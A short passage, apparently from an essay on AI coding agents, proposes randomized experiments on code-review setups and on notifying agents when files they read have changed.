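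Companies with many users could fill this gap fairly easily. Cognition could randomly assign each set of changes to a reviewer with or without the coder's history, then count confirmed bugs and false alarms. To test the effect of stale information, a developer could record every case where a file changes after an agent reads it, notify the agent in a random half of those cases, and compare how much of the work has to be redone.
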